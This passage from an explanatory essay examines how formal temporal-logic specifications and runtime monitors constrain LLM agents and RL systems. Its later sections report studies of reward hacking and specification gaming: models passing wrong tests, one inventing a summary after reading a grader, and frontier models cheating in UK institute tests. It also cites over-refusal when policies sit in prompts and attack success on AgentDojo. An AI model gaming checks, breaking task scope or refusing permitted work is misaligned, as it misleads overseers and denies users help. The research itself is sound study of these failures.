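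This is possible because rules such as the authentication rule only forbid calls, so an agent that never calls a tool conforms perfectly, like the delivery robot that never leaves its charger. Such an agent has zero utility except on tasks where the right outcome is to change nothing. The theorem also implies 100% conformance if the rules capture the policy and the software works as described, so the experiment's utility figures are more informative than its conformance figures.

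Enforcement can help an agent finish its task, because the call that replaces a rule-breaking one may succeed. On the retail tasks, Agent-C raised the utility of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B from 25.5% to 53.3%, while DynaGuard lowered it from 25.5% to 9.6%.

Other experiments have found a much larger gap between blocking bad actions and completing tasks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce rules for such agents. In one of these studies, also on τ-bench, enforcement blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a refusal, they tended to try other forbidden actions instead of a permitted one. Model size can't fully explain the low completion rate. The study used two fairly small open-weight models, but Qwen3-8B, which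 is also small, reached 42.1% on the retail tasks with Agent-C. Letting the model replace a rejected call may also matter, but nobody has compared the two systems on the same models.

### How "0% harm" was measured

Kamath and colleagues report that agents with Agent-C caused harm in 0% of runs on the adversarial tasks. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm in 29.4% of retail runs and 11.8% of airline runs. For each task, the researchers listed by hand the calls that would achieve the customer's forbidden goal. But they counted a run as harmful only if the agent both completed the harmful task and broke the policy.

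A run that obeys the policy therefore can't count as harmful, so 100% conformance means 0% harm by definition, and the harm figure adds no further evidence. The experiment does show that Agent-C stopped particular harmful outcomes that occurred without it, such as refunds to the wrong account, but it can't reveal harm that the policy fails to forbid. To find such harm, the researchers would have to judge outcomes without looking at whether the agent had obeyed the rules, for example by asking customers or the shop's staff what went wrong.

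The authentication rule permits a good deal that a shop might not want. After one successful lookup, an agent can do any of the following without violating it:

- read all of that customer's orders, including ones the customer never asked about
- read the same order again and again
- read an order long after the lookup, since the authentication never expires
- misstate the order's contents in its reply, or include details that the customer didn't need
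- read the order and then do nothing to help

This list comes from analysing the rule, and Kamath and colleagues don't report any agent behaving in these ways. Other rules could cover some of the cases. A limit on the number of reads would be easy to write, but a rule against unnecessary reads is harder because the trace would need a label for what the customer asked about. No rule about tool calls can constrain the content of a reply.

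### Contracts and their coverage

A newer system, ContrAgent, separates what the agent must do from what its environment must provide. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write each requirement as a *contract*, a pair of LTLf formulas that state an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent. The assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and the guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. The monitor can report which of the two failed. Assumptions may refer only to things the environment decides, such as tool results and permissions. This gives some protection against an agent satisfying its specification by making the assumption false, as the corridor robot did.

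The atomic propositions are simple tests, such as "the agent calls the refund tool", "the amount is at most $42" or "there have been at most two transfers". The checks don't use a language model, so the same trace always gets the same verdict. ContrAgent uses the contracts to block calls during a run and to score recorded runs. At the end of the session, it reminds the agent of any unmet requirement, such as "send a confirmation after every refund", and records a failure if the agent still doesn't meet it.

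Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven domains. Some tasks ask for things the policy permits, and others ask for things it forbids. The benchmark scores the two groups separately, which makes an agent that does nothing easy to identify, because it would score 0% on the permitted tasks and 100% on the forbidden ones. The table shows the averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

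| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the policy | 91% | 32% |
| Policy in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Putting the policy in the prompt made the agent refuse many requests that it should have granted, especially under complicated policies. It completed only 18% of permitted tasks with ten or more constraints, while ContrAgent's agent completed all of them. With a weaker model, the prompt blocked 45% of forbidden tasks, down from 94%, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. The weaker model also completed fewer permitted tasks under ContrAgent (68%, down from 90%), because a monitor doesn't make the model better at the task.

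The 98% figure doesn't hold for every way an agent can break the policy. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from 23 models, the contracts caught only about 75%. To test whether wrong labels caused the misses, they replaced the most influential label with its true value, which raised the detection rate by just 0.3 percentage points. The other misses came from constraints that the contract library omitted, so about a quarter of the unsafe runs satisfied every formula in it.

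Coverage also depends on the information available to the monitor. For another benchmark, τ²-bench, the library has 37 rules that ContrAgent can check using tool names, arguments and call order. It omits policy rules that depend on facts in the database, whereas Agent-C reads such facts through functions that the tools' developers provide. Neither system checks the meaning of the agent's replies. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks hidden in emails and other tool outputs, the contracts cut the attacks' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3% in replayed runs. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82% involved no harmful tool call.

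A single conformance figure also does not show which rules the agent broke. On τ²-bench, Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks on all four attempts, depending on the domain, but never completed a task four times without a violation. This was mainly because it broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn in 97–99% of its otherwise successful runs. Without that rule, the share of tasks completed four times with no violation rises from 0% to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains.

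Dantas and colleagues compare the coverage of seven earlier systems, including Agent-C. Most of them check the order of actions and the use of tools. None fully checks whether the identifiers an agent supplies are genuine, although Agent-C does so in part, and none fully covers interactions between several agents. The survey rates the evidence that runtime enforcement achieves 100% conformance as "Very Low", its lowest grade, because the evidence consists of two studies in narrow domains. For the rules themselves, the proof is better evidence than more benchmark runs would be. The low grade is more relevant to whether a set of rules captures the whole policy, which the theorem doesn't address. (The survey has its own gaps, since a later check found 11 relevant studies that it had missed.)

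### Guarantees without probabilities

Agent-C's theorem covers every run that ends normally, so it is stronger in one way than a high satisfaction probability. But it doesn't give the probability that a run ends normally or that the customer gets the refund, and neither do Xiao and colleagues' contracts.

ProbGuard, one of the systems in the survey, estimates the chance of a future violation as the agent works and intervenes if the chance is too high. It bases the estimate on a Markov chain, a model of how likely each situation is to lead to each other one, which it learns from recordings of the agent's past runs. In driving tests, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms. For household agents, it cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks.

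According to Dantas and colleagues, ProbGuard comes with PAC-style bounds, which relate the accuracy of its warnings to the number of recorded runs. Such bounds apply to runs that resemble the recordings. If the operator replaces the agent's language model or gives it a new tool, the old chain may no longer describe its behaviour. Agent-C's rules still hold after a change of model, because the solver checks each call no matter how the model produced it.

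The two approaches suit different requirements. The authentication rule has a clear boundary that a monitor can enforce at a single call. A rule against collisions may have no such boundary, because by the time a car is one step from a collision, refusing an action no longer helps. Dantas and colleagues suggest combining early warnings with hard blocks for the most certain and severe violations.

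### Translating written policies into formulas

All these systems start from formulas, whereas companies write their policies in ordinary language. Language models can translate these policies into formulas, but the results are more often well-formed than correct. *LTLGuard* (2026) tests how well small models translate into LTL, with and without aids such as showing them relevant examples and restricting their output to LTL's grammar. The survey gives comparable figures for PDDL, a language for describing planning problems.

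| Translation | Well-formed | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B into LTL, no aids | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| Mistral-7B into LTL, with aids | 92.8% | 38.5% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B into LTL, no aids | 51.4% | 31.4% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B into LTL, with aids | 92.8% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o into PDDL | 96.1% | 24.8% |

Dantas and colleagues report that between 44.4% and 86.11% of translations into LTL are correct, depending on how the system resolves ambiguities. The models in the table are well behind today's best, so current error rates are probably lower. Knowing the kinds of mistake is still useful because a wrong formula can look plausible.

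*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tested GPT-4o on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. The model found 98.5% of the atomic propositions but had trouble with the relations between them. In one example, it treated "unless" as a simple negation, although the requirement meant "until a condition occurs".

A mistake like this could ruin the authentication rule. Take the sentence "the agent must not read an order unless its owner has authenticated", with r and a as before. The correct formula is ¬r W a. A translator that overlooks the passage of time might instead write

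G (¬a → ¬r),

which forbids reading an order at any step without an authentication *at that same step*. The agent makes one call at a time, so a and r are never true together, and the formula forbids every read. An agent held to this rule would have perfect conformance and could never tell a customer what was in an order.

Other mistakes make a rule too weak. According to *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), current models often succeed within a few attempts when a requirement has a clear trigger, response and time span. But for one requirement, they often reversed the implication. If a shop's policy is "every refund needs approval", the reversed formula requires a refund for every approval and allows refunds without approval. Another requirement let only the person who started a call talk, while everyone else could only listen. The models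 often wrote a formula that covered only the speaker or only the listeners.

A reviewer who can't read LTL may still be able to judge example traces. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) generates traces that one candidate formula accepts and another rejects. For the two versions of the authentication rule, one such trace is a successful lookup followed by a read, which the shop would want to allow. ContrAgent translates each formula back into ordinary language for a person to check. Its results come from libraries that people had inspected, and Xiao and colleagues leave the correctness of fully automatic translation to future work.

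Kamath and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the retail policy, tool descriptions and a sample rule, then used the rules it wrote to supervise Qwen3-8B. Conformance was 100% and utility 42.1%, the same as with the handwritten rules. Kamath and colleagues print both versions of the rule for reading a customer's profile and call both correct. The handwritten one requires the profile to belong to the customer whom the agent looked up, but the model's version, as printed, requires only that some lookup succeeded. The test was unlikely to reveal the missing condition because it used only ordinary retail tasks, in which customers ask about their own accounts.

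## Whether formal semantics reduce specification gaming or move it

The profile rule that a language model wrote for the shop's agent has an exact meaning, but an agent could satisfy it while opening a stranger's profile. Specification gaming can happen whenever a specification permits behavior its author didn't want and an agent finds that behavior. Still, several researchers adopted temporal logic because they thought it would remedy gaming.

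### Two different gaps

In *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*, Sun and Shoukry (2022) say that designers struggle to put their exact intent into a reward function, which they call a well-known weakness of reinforcement learning. They name specification gaming as their reason for stating a robot's mission in temporal logic.

Li, Ma and Belta (2017), in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, use the example of a robot learning to operate an oven, which must set the temperature, preheat the oven, open the door, put the dish in and close the door, in that order. If the reward is a weighted sum of hand-picked terms, it may rise even though the robot is no closer to doing these steps correctly. They call this reward hacking. They instead use a formula's robustness score as the reward, because a score above zero guarantees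 that the run satisfies the formula.

Other researchers expect formal semantics to move specification gaming elsewhere. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collected 26 cases of surprising machine behaviour, many of them examples of specification gaming. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a language model on the verdicts of a program verifier and concluded that this "moves reward design into the formal artifact". *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) contains the premises of both views, since it calls formal specifications unambiguous but also distinguishes the literal specification from the intended one.

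The two views are compatible because they concern different gaps. Li, Ma and Belta want to close the gap between the reward and the formula, and a correct construction does so within the limits of discounting and finite data. Tan is concerned with the gap between the formula and what the designer wants. An unambiguous formula determines which runs satisfy it, but some of those runs may not be what the designer wants.

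### The boat that never finished

In the video game CoastRunners, boats race around a course and earn points for hitting targets along the way. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent on the game's score, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

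In a hypothetical example, a boat that completes the course collects 60 points, while a circling boat collects 3 points every 10 seconds. The circling boat catches up after 200 seconds and stays ahead from then on.

If f means "the boat has crossed the finish line" and the task is F f, circling forever earns nothing, wherever the targets are. The formula removes a real form of gaming, and the designer doesn't have to notice the lagoon or work out how quickly the targets return. But a numerical reward of 1 for crossing the line and 0 for everything else would have removed it too, because the improvement comes from rewarding the finish instead of the points. Using logic encourages this choice, since F f has no place for points.

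The rest of the agent's behaviour remains open. F f allows the boat to burn, ram its rivals and come last. To require a win, the designer could write

¬o U f,

where o means "another boat has finished". An agent can satisfy this by racing well, but also by sinking the other boats. Adding G ¬r, where r means "the boat hits another boat", rules out ramming but still allows the agent to weave about so that nobody can pass. If the start and finish are the same line, the agent might also turn around at the start and cross it backwards. A list of checkpoints fixes that:

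F (c₁ ∧ F (c₂ ∧ F f)).

Each clause that the designer adds with "and" can only shrink the set of runs that satisfy the formula. A reward can outweigh a numerical penalty, however. If a win is worth 100 points and ramming loses 5, ramming increases the expected score whenever it raises the chance of winning by more than five percentage points. If the designer instead adds G ¬r (never ram) to the formula, no run that includes ramming counts as a success.

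However, permitting fewer runs doesn't necessarily make every bad behaviour rarer. An agent that used to win by ramming may start to weave, which it had no reason to do before. Both sides are right in the sense that the new clause reduces what the specification permits but can also shift the agent from one bad behaviour to another.

Dharna and colleagues describe a real example of specification gaming moving. In battles based on the game StarCraft II, agents earned reward for damaging enemy units. Some of these units have shields that regrow, so the agents repeatedly damaged the shields and let them recover instead of destroying the units. After the researchers fixed this loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

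A formula also inherits any weakness in its labels, as with the delivery robot that could hold its parcel up to the camera. In another of the cases, people watched videos of a robot hand and judged which attempts looked most like grasping an object. The hand similarly learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

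### How proxies come back

Researchers sometimes reward points instead of the finish because, in many tasks, an untrained agent almost never reaches the end. NetHack is a dungeon game whose aim is to fetch an amulet from the bottom and return to the surface. A program can easily detect success, but Dharna and colleagues explain that success is so rare that an agent rewarded only for it has nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore often train agents on the game's score. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over. The formula F (amulet returned) would not reward this, but an agent trained on it would probably learn nothing.

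Designers who use formulas face the same pressure to reward progress. Potential-based shaping does this without changing which policies are optimal, but quantitative semantics don't offer the same guarantee.

Mountain Car, a task Adalat and Belardinelli used, shows the danger. An underpowered car must rock back and forth to reach a flag on a hill, and reaching the flag ends the episode. Their quantitative specification gives a weight of 50 to "eventually reach the goal" and 25 to "eventually go fast", with speed as a hint about how to reach the goal. The goal label's value is the fraction of the distance covered.

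Suppose the car gets 95% of the way to the flag and then rolls back. Because "eventually" keeps the highest value so far, the goal formula then gives a reward of 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 at every later step, wherever the car is. With 100 steps left and a discount factor of 0.99, that adds up to about 3,000. Touching the flag gives a reward of 50 once and ends the episode. The car therefore does best by getting close to the flag and never touching it, much like the boat in the lagoon. The Boolean version doesn't create this incentive because it gives a reward only at the flag.

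Adalat and Belardinelli don't report any agent behaving this way, but their agents may not have learned the task well enough to benefit from doing so. The designer could fix the incentive by rewarding only changes in progress, or by making the final reward large enough to outweigh the later rewards. Either way, someone has to check the reward values again, which the formula was supposed to make unnecessary.

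### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), give a precise account of when optimising one objective can harm another. Let J₁(π) be a policy's expected reward under the proxy that the agent optimises, and J₂(π) its expected reward under the designer's true objective. The pair is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

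J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

π′ earns more proxy reward than π, but the designer prefers π. If no such pair of policies exists, an agent can never make the outcome worse for the designer by increasing its proxy reward.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable if the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean.

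We can ask the same question about formulas. If nothing is random, a policy either satisfies a formula or doesn't, so an acceptance reward only distinguishes satisfying policies from violating ones. By the definition, the formula is unhackable exactly when the worst way of satisfying it is at least as good as the best way of violating it. The results below use a, b and k for a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen.

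| Formula | Value of each room (a, b, k) | Worst way to satisfy | Best way to violate | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F a | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| F a ∧ F b | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | no |
| F a ∧ F b ∧ F k | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 2 | no |
| F a ∧ F b | 1, 1, 3 | 2 | 4 | yes |

The second row shows that a formula can safely omit something the owner wants. The last row shows that whether the omission is safe depends on how much the omitted thing matters. For the boat, F f is hackable if the designer would rather the boat race cleanly and break down just before the line than wreck three rivals and finish.

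Unhackability is much harder to achieve when policies can choose actions at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that on the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of objectives is unhackable only if one is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. Limiting the set to policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy doesn't help. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

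A reward for acceptance by an automaton depends on what happened earlier, so it doesn't meet the last assumption if the state is only the environment's. It does meet the assumption in the product MDP, where the state also includes the automaton's state. If the designer's true objective also needs some memory, we can add that memory to the state in the same way. The theorem then covers discounted acceptance rewards on any finite product.

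For satisfaction probability itself, a shorter argument works, adapted from one by Skalse and colleagues for policies with memory. Let P(π) be the probability that π satisfies the formula and U(π) the designer's average score for its runs. If a robot tosses a weighted coin at the start to choose which of two policies to follow, its P and U are the averages of the two policies' values, using the coin's probabilities as weights.

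Suppose π₁ and π₂ satisfy the formula equally often, but the designer prefers π₁. Suppose also that some π₃ satisfies it more often than either. A robot that usually follows π₂ and occasionally π₃ then has a higher P than π₁. If it follows π₃ rarely enough, its U is still below that of π₁. The formula therefore prefers the mixture and the designer prefers π₁, so the pair is hackable. (If no policy has a higher P, we can take one with a lower P and mix a little of it into π₁.)

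An acceptance reward that gives some policies different values is therefore hackable whenever the designer prefers one of two policies with the same satisfaction probability, such as the two routes past the vase. The argument does not require discounting or a finite automaton, and it also holds for infinite traces.

Even the formula that names all three rooms fails this stricter test. One robot cleans all three rooms in half of its runs and none in the other half, while another always cleans exactly two. The first robot satisfies the formula with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0, but the first cleans 1.5 rooms on average and the second cleans 2. An owner who cares about the average number of clean rooms prefers the second robot, and an all-or-nothing formula can't represent that preference.

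This result has fewer practical implications than it may seem to. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks one pair of policies wrongly, even if no learner would ever find them. The theorem also applies to every numerical reward that doesn't rank policies exactly as the designer does, so it gives no reason to prefer numbers to logic. It does show that formal semantics don't exempt a reward from the problem. Skalse and colleagues suggest limiting the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and validating a trained policy before deployment.

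### Training on a verifier's verdict

The most detailed evidence about optimising against a formal specification comes from programming. In the programming language Dafny, each function can carry a contract. A *precondition*, marked "requires", is a condition the inputs must satisfy, and a *postcondition*, marked "ensures", is a condition the result must satisfy. An automatic verifier tries to prove that the function meets its contract for every permitted input.

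Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, to write Dafny programs. Each task consisted of a description in English, a contract and an empty function to fill in. Tan used 618 tasks for training and 265 for validation. A program scored 1 if the verifier accepted it, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. Programs that altered the contract or switched off verification also scored 0.

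Average validation reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581, then fell to 0.539 by the end of training. A program could earn 0.1 for compiling even if the verifier rejected it, so at the peak the verifier accepted between 53% of programs (if every rejected program compiled) and 58% (if none did).

Tan then inspected the model's answers to five validation tasks at successive points in training and found that they had become short and repetitive. In a task called Cowbell Packing, the contract required only that the result be at least 0, so the model's function returned 0 for every input. The verifier correctly accepted the function, but the function doesn't solve the problem in the description.

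In another task, the function had to compute the remaining area of a farm. The contract required the result to equal RemainingFarmArea(a, b), a helper function that the task already defined as a·b − a − b + 1, and the model's function just called the helper. Tan classes both this answer and the cowbell program as specification hacking. The cowbell program is useless, but the farm program gives the right answer. Its fault is that it defeats the purpose of the training task, which was to make the model work out the algorithm.

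Five tasks are too few to show how much of the rise from 0.022 to 0.581 came from answers like these. To get cleaner data, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks for difficulty, how well the contract matched the description, and how much it gave away. The filter kept 1,149 tasks, including only 196 of the 677 from the original experiment's source. A new training run then went as follows.

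| Tasks | Reward before training | Best validation reward | Final validation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.022 | 0.581 | 0.539 |
| Filtered | 0.003 | 0.247 | 0.097 |

The drop doesn't measure how much gaming there was, because the filter also removed easy tasks, the new set drew on more sources, and the model had to answer in a different format. The last figure may not be a pass rate of 9.7%, as Tan's summary describes it, because under this reward a model would also score 0.097 if 97% of its programs compiled and none passed.

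A later run with a larger model and up to four attempts per task had a final pass rate of 31.1%. Tan warns that too many things changed at once to attribute the result to the extra attempts.

Tan's analysis also explains why weak contracts can have a large influence on training. The method compares several answers to the same task and learns only if their rewards differ. If each of K answers passes independently with probability p, this happens with probability

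1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ.

Tan's first experiment used K = 8 attempts per task. At that setting, a task that the model can game on half of its attempts produces a learning signal 99% of the time, while a task that it can't game and solves once in a hundred attempts does so only 8% of the time. Removing the weak contracts therefore also removes much of the learning signal, and Tan found that the resulting reward was harder to train on.

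### What carries over to temporal formulas

The numbers above don't predict how often a robot would game a temporal specification, because a Dafny contract relates a function's inputs to its result rather than describing a sequence of events. Tan's contracts also came in large collections, whereas an engineer may spend days on the formula for one robot.

The cowbell problem applies directly to formal specifications. "The result is at least 0" and "the boat eventually finishes" are both true requirements, but they leave out most of the task, so even a perfect checker rewards any behaviour that meets them. The problem with partial credit applies too. Tan found that the 0.1 reward for compiling drew the model towards programs that compiled but proved nothing, and a reward for intermediate steps in an automaton can have a similar effect if the designer doesn't base it on a potential function.

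The leaked helper has no close counterpart in temporal-logic tasks. A formula for a delivery robot may reveal which places to visit and in what order, but it is meant to specify that, and the robot still has to make the trip. Temporal tasks also have weaknesses that Tan's didn't. The Dafny verifier checks the program itself for every permitted input, while a robot's monitor depends on sensors and usually covers only some of the situations that could arise.

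### When the model writes the specification

Training models to write stronger contracts creates another target to optimise. *SpecRL* (2026) trains a model to write specifications for existing code and warns of two annotations that make verification easy. "Ensures true" places no condition on the result, and "requires false" rules out every input, so any program satisfies either one. A reward based on verification would rank these annotations above a serious attempt that the verifier can't prove. *SpecRL* therefore gives both annotations a reward of 0, and does the same if the model changes the code or adds assumptions.

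These are the crudest forms of vacuity, and a simple check catches them. "The result is at least 0" would pass that check because it excludes some programs. Detecting that it is too weak requires comparing it with something else.

Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) make such a comparison in *Re:Form*. They also train models to write Dafny specifications for given code, and their benchmark distinguishes specifications that only verify from those that are also stronger than a reference specification. An empty contract would verify but wouldn't be stronger than any useful reference. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote most of their training references by annotating a data set of 20,000 functions, and nobody checked each annotation by hand. If a reference is weak, a model's specification can be stronger than it and still omit important requirements.

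Yan and colleagues acknowledge that verified code may behave in ways its specification doesn't capture, so they propose translating the user's request and the finished code into formal specifications separately, then checking whether the two are equivalent. This would catch the cowbell program if the translation of the request included how many cowbells fit. If the user never mentioned a requirement, or if both translations omitted the same one, the check would find nothing wrong.

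### Gaming in recent models

Recent language models still exploit their specifications. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, a model must complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The grading program, which the model can read, checks only whether every task has an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed the empty file, read the grading program and invented a summary of an article that didn't exist.

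Two of the settings use programming problems in which one test expects a wrong answer. The model may decline to submit anything, so if it passes every test, it has chosen to write code that is wrong. The tests are as unambiguous as any formula, but their clarity doesn't stop a model from exploiting the mistake. All the frontier models gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. (Newer models have since replaced all three.)

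The study also compared four pairs of open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. This training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% elsewhere. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, because the earlier models often couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to game them. Still, a formula checker is also an automatic source of reward, so it is worth testing for the same effect when training a language model on one.

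Telling a model not to exploit a particular feature, or letting it give up, lowered gaming rates substantially but not to zero. Averaged across settings, every model gamed more with high reasoning effort than with low, but each gamed less in at least one setting.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested for a different kind of failure, counting a model as cheating if it left the permitted scope of a task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five frontier models in the institute's cybersecurity tests cheated, and when asked afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. The institute did not prompt the models to cheat, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

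These models broke written rules, whereas the model that passed a faulty test followed its task as written. Formal specifications help much more with violations of written rules. A monitor can block every call that breaks a rule such as "never contact machines outside this network", but it can't enforce rules missing from the specification.

### The comparison nobody has made

To test whether formulas reduce gaming overall, we would have to give designers the same task, have some write numerical rewards and others write formulas, and judge the trained agents against the intended behavior, which neither group's specification would fully state. No published experiment appears to do this.

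Adalat and Belardinelli's comparison of handwritten rewards with formulas comes closest to testing this, and it scored agents on a measure of task completion that they never saw. But in their environments, as in cart-pole, that measure typically overlaps with the formula. In Sokoban, a box-pushing task about side effects, the formula penalises pushing the box against a wall. The results therefore show how well agents learn what a designer has stated, but little about what happens to requirements the designer left out. Bacchiani's off-switch experiment has the same limit, since its formula specifies the button that the agent must not press.

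*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) provides a model for the missing experiment. It builds a small environment with a known, deliberate difference between the reward the agent receives and the true objective, so the researchers can measure exactly how much a remedy helps.

In the new experiment, one team could build several such environments and fix the true objective for each, including some requirements that people would normally take for granted. Other people would then write specifications from a plain description of each task. One group would write ordinary numerical rewards and another would write temporal formulas, with the same time and labels available. A third group would write a numerical reward that gives reward only for final success. This group would help show whether any advantage for formulas comes simply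 from dropping intermediate points like those in the boat race.

In small environments, the researchers could compute the best policy for each specification exactly. Testing only trained agents could make formulas look safer than they are, because an agent that never learns a sparse-reward task also never games it. The researchers could then train agents to see which loopholes the agents find through ordinary learning.

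The researchers should record whether each failure violates a requirement the designer wrote down or one the designer left out. If formulas reduce gaming, a smaller share of the specifications written as formulas should have a best policy that behaves badly. If formulas only move gaming, that share should stay about the same, but more of the failures should violate unwritten requirements. Detecting a drop in the share from 50% to 20%, at the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, would take about 36 designers per group if each wrote one specification. Detecting a drop from 50% to 40% would take about 385 per group.

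## Finding what a specification leaves out

Until recently, proving that software meets a formal specification took years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how AI has changed this. In a project with the company Theorem, Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines.

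A typical proof covers only a single-threaded test program, built from one library for RISC-V processors and running in a mathematical model of Linux. It shows that the program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report, Claude produced the statements to be proved by translating existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of inputs to look for crashes. The proofs don't show that a library works correctly. An image decoder that returned a black picture for every file would satisfy a specification that only rules out crashes.

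Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that proofs suit language models because a small checking program rejects every invalid proof, so a model's mistakes do no harm. But the checker will accept a valid proof of a useless statement. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, points out that someone must first specify how an application should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it. As proofs become easier to produce, the statement being proved becomes the more likely source of failure. The delivery robot could still break the vase even if its policy were proved to satisfy F d ∧ (¬d U p) ∧ G ¬w.

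### Checks that need only the formula

A designer can check by computer whether any trace satisfies the formula. For the delivery task, run A satisfies it. Suppose the designer then adds G ¬p, because fragile parcels should travel on a trolley and never in the gripper. The ordering clause ¬d U p requires a pickup at some point, which contradicts G ¬p, so the check finds that no trace satisfies the new formula.

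The opposite check is to look for a trace that violates the formula. Run B violates the delivery formula by touching wet floor, so the formula isn't trivially true. But a formula can pass this check even if every real run satisfies it. A designer who wants "whenever the robot has picked up the parcel, it delivers it" might write F (p → d) by mistake. The implication is true whenever the gripper is empty, and the gripper starts empty, so every real run satisfies the formula. The check still finds a violating trace, in which the robot holds the parcel from the first step onwards and the parcel never reaches the desk. The check exposes the mistake only if the designer adds the fact that the gripper starts empty.

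If the designer specifies which events the agent controls, a synthesis tool can determine whether any agent could guarantee the formula. If colleagues can also put parcels on the desk, no robot can guarantee the delivery formula, because a colleague could deliver the parcel before the robot has touched it. The failed check shows that the specification omits the assumption that nobody else moves the parcel.

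None of these checks can reveal the missing vase clause. Let φ be the delivery formula and ψ the forgotten clause. Any trace that satisfies φ ∧ ψ also satisfies φ, and any agent that can guarantee φ ∧ ψ can guarantee φ, so omitting ψ makes the checks for contradictions and achievability easier to pass. Omitting clauses does make the triviality check harder to pass, but a specification passes it as long as one remaining clause excludes at least one trace.

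### Altering a good run

Negative tests are examples of bad behaviour that the specification should reject. A simple way to produce candidates is to change the labels of a good run. The table does this with run A, again treating each run as finished at its last step.

| Change to run A | Labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The robot never holds the parcel | { }, { }, { }, { }, {d}, {d} | rejected |
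| The robot crosses wet floor | { }, { }, {p}, {p, w}, {d}, {d} | rejected |
| The parcel never arrives | { }, { }, {p}, {p}, {p}, {p} | rejected |
| The parcel leaves the desk again | { }, { }, {p}, {p}, {d}, { } | accepted |
| The gripper is empty for a step on the way | { }, { }, {p}, { }, {d}, {d} | accepted |
| The robot first waits for 10,000 steps | { } 10,000 times, then run A | accepted |

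The first three rows confirm that each clause affects which runs satisfy the formula, while the last three show possible omissions. The formula doesn't require the parcel to stay on the desk, so a parcel that slides off immediately counts as delivered. Replacing F d with F G d fixes that, because over a finished run it requires the parcel to be on the desk at the last step. Adding a deadline rules out the long wait.

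A person has to judge the fifth row. The robot may have set the parcel down to open a door, which is fine, or dropped it, which isn't, and both events produce the same labels. If a reviewer approves one recorded run but rejects another with identical labels, no formula over p, d and w can accept the first and reject the second, so the designer knows that a proposition is missing. Two recordings of the robot, one with the vase intact and one with it broken, would reveal in the same way that the specification omits the vase. But altering labels can't produce that pair, since no label describes the vase, so someone has to think of the vase or see the robot break it.

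### Negative tests for programs

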